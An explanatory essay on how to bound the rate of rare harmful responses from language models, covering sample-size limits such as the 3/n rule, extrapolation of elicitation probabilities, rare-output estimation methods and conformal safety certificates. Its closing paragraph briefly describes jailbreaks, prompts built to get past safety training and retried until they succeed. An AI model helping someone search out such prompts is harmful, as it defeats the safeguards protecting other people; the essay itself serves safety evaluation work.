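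They trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harm, and counted a win only when a response was both preferred and safer. They tested the models on 100 randomly chosen prompts and averaged the win rate over the worst 12.5%, so each tail score depends on only 12 or 13 prompts. The best risk-averse model scored 37.1% and the best comparable risk-neutral one about ten points less, but the printed uncertainties were 9.5 points for the first and 8 to 12 for the second. The model trained with CVaR over the worst 12.5% of opponents scored 30.8%, against 36.8% for the one trained over the worst 25%, so training on a deeper tail didn't help.

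Each policy generated 400 responses, four per prompt. A harmful response with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would not appear in about two-thirds of such tests.

### What a clean test shows

A developer can also test the trained model by sampling its responses. If the true rate of harmful responses is p, the probability that n independent responses are all harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. When a test finds no harmful responses, setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n.

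| Responses tested, none harmful | 95% upper bound on the harm rate | Harmful responses per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. Tests of that size can detect harm rates down to roughly 1% to 0.1%, so a published rate of 0% means little unless the number of tests is also reported.

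When a test of n responses finds no harm, the bound is 3/n. It rises only to 4.7/n if the test finds one harmful response, and to 6.3/n if it finds two. If the judge detects only 80% of harmful responses, the bound after a clean test is 3.75/n. If the judge also raises a false alarm once in 1,000 responses, a test of 10,000 will produce about ten false alarms, and someone has to read the flagged responses to find out whether any are harmful.

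Developers using offline training usually want to know whether it has raised the harm rate, and detecting an increase takes more data than bounding one model's rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from p to 2p at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs about 24/p responses from each model. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, that is 24,000 responses before training and 24,000 after. Two small tests can both find no harmful responses even if the rate has risen a lot.

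The 3/n rule also assumes independent tests, and repeated responses to the same prompt are not independent. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 always triggers a harmful response and the rest never do. A test with one response to each of 3,000 different prompts misses the harm 5% of the time. A test with 30 responses to each of 100 prompts has the same number of responses but misses it 90% of the time. If a developer finds failures, trains the model to avoid them and runs the same prompts again, a clean result applies only to those prompts, not to the population they came from.

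### Forecasting beyond the test

Jones and colleagues try to learn more from a small test by recording how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, not just whether it did. They call this the query's elicitation probability. Risk tends to be concentrated in the few queries with the highest probabilities. The researchers found that the largest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets bigger.

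A developer can measure how elicitation probabilities grow toward the tail of a small query set and extrapolate to a larger one. In one example, an evaluation set of 1,000 queries gives the elicitation probabilities that mark off the top 1% and the top 0.1%. The developer uses the increase between these two thresholds to forecast the threshold for the top 0.001%, which corresponds to the worst query in a deployment of 100,000.

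As a simplified example, suppose the top-1% value is one in a million, the top-0.1% value is one in 100,000, and each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies the value by ten. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour once in 1,000 attempts. Someone counting harmful responses in a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found none.

Extrapolation can estimate risks below the 3/n limit, but it assumes that the trend continues where there is no data. In a set of 1,000 queries, the top 1% is ten queries and the top 0.1% is one, so the estimate depends on very few queries. Extrapolation also works only if the dangerous queries are extreme cases of the kind already in the sample. If the model gives lethal advice about one cleaning product, and one query in 50,000 mentions that product, the 1,000 queries will probably contain no sign of the problem.

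The elicitation probabilities take some effort to obtain. Log-probabilities cover only the exact wordings that someone checks. Sampling can estimate the total probability over all wordings, but the 3/n limit also applies to each query's estimate.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another line of work tries to calculate a tiny probability from the model's internals or from a directed search. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the problem for small transformers as finding how often a particular rare token is the model's most likely next token when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution. The model always outputs its most likely token, so all the randomness comes from the inputs, which makes this a problem of rare prompts.

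They compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare token, then weights each input to correct for the search. An input that the search made 1,000 times as likely as normal gets a weight of one thousandth. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's logits, the scores it gives to tokens, and uses the tail of that distribution to estimate the probability of the rare event. Importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling.

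Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, study the same task for probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, on models with one, two and four layers. They report that importance sampling often finds no triggering input for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton used a scoring rule that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that turns a zero into a positive number. Fitting the formula requires the true probabilities, which a developer with a real model would not have.

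Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), an activation-based method, avoids estimates of zero by creating n² artificial activations from n inputs. It splits each input's internal activation into a part that points towards the target token and a remainder, then combines every such part with every remainder. This treats the two parts as independent, but they often aren't, and the result tends to be an overestimate.

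Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the probability of a very rare event by splitting it into a chain of common ones. Their method starts with a population of activations and sets a threshold on how close each is to producing the target token. It discards those below the threshold, copies the rest, shifts the copies slightly while keeping them typical of normal inputs, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round. If half survive every time, 30 rounds reach a probability of about one in a billion. The method is unbiased only to the extent that its fitted model of normal activations is right.

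The best method depended on how the score penalized errors. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD could do better because it tends to overestimate. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule is of the second kind, with a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. That seems appropriate for an audit of catastrophic harm, since people would take a false zero as reassurance.

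These methods are still far from answering the bath question. They estimate the probability of one known token on inputs from a specified distribution, whereas harm is a property of a whole response that a judge has to recognise. Wu and Hilton suggest that training a model to minimise an estimate of the probability of bad behaviour would generalise adversarial training, in which a developer searches for inputs that cause failures and trains on them. This could in principle penalise harm that no sample has shown, but if the estimator returned zero, there would be nothing for training to reduce.

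### Certificates from labelled samples

Conformal methods and their relatives turn a labelled sample into a guarantee without assuming any particular distribution. *Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) uses one of these methods, Learn-then-Test, to choose safe training data for simulated robots. The paper deals with offline reinforcement learning, where a dataset consists of recorded runs, and it counts a run as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget.

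A model trained on preference comparisons gives every run a safety score. The researchers draw 200 runs at random and label each one safe or unsafe. Starting with a strict cut-off that keeps the top 15% of scores, they test whether the labelled runs above it rule out an unsafe share greater than 25%. If the cut-off passes, they loosen it and test again, stopping at the first failure. The procedure has at most a 10% probability of certifying a selection whose unsafe share is above 25%. It issues no certificate if even the strictest cut-off fails, and it issued one for only four of the fifteen tasks.

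The 25% level is far from a rare-harm guarantee because the sample is small. About 30 of the 200 labelled runs fall above the strictest cut-off. Even if all 30 are safe, the lowest limit the method could certify on the unsafe share at this confidence is about 7%. Certifying 0.1% would take about 2,300 labelled runs above the cut-off with none unsafe. The method makes no assumptions about the shape of the distribution, but sample size still limits its guarantee, as in the 3/n rule.

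Issued certificates can also be false more than 10% of the time, because the 10% limit applies to the probability that the procedure both issues a certificate and is wrong. If a procedure issued certificates only 12% of the time, up to five in six of them could be false without exceeding the limit.

Haroon and Fleming certify the training set and state explicitly that the policy has no guarantee. In their results, a policy trained to imitate only runs known to be safe had an average cost of 32.9 on the PointButton2 task, above the budget of 25. Even with perfectly filtered data, the policy failed to meet a limit on average cost, which is a much weaker requirement than avoiding rare disasters.

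The same test could certify a filter on a language model's answers. A developer would sample prompts and the model's responses, have experts label them, and make the filter strict enough that at most a fraction α of the released answers is harmful. The guarantee would cover the model's own responses, including those that no preference pair contained. But the labeled responses would have to come from the trained model, so another round of training would require a new sample.

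### When the prompts change

All these bounds depend on the prompt distribution. Huang and colleagues average reward over a fixed prompt distribution, the 3/n rule holds only if the test prompts are drawn from the same population as the real ones, and Haroon and Fleming's certificate applies to the pool from which they drew their labels.

If the mix of prompts changes moderately between testing and deployment, the bound on the harm rate weakens in proportion. When no prompt is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the harm rate can be at most ten times the rate in the test population, so an upper bound of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. New kinds of prompt are a bigger problem because the test provides no evidence about them. If 1% of real traffic concerns a subject that the test left out, every answer to it could be harmful, so the bound can't go below 1% no matter how many other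 prompts the developer tested.

Parulekar and Liu mention that jailbreaks, prompts written to get past a model's safety training, can make a statistically negligible failure common. Someone who wants a harmful answer looks for the prompt that works best and can try it repeatedly. A prompt that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will succeed at least once in 1,000 tries about 63% of the time. Guarding against such a user would require a bound on the failure rate for the worst prompt they can find, and a bound on the average over ordinary prompts hardly limits that rate.
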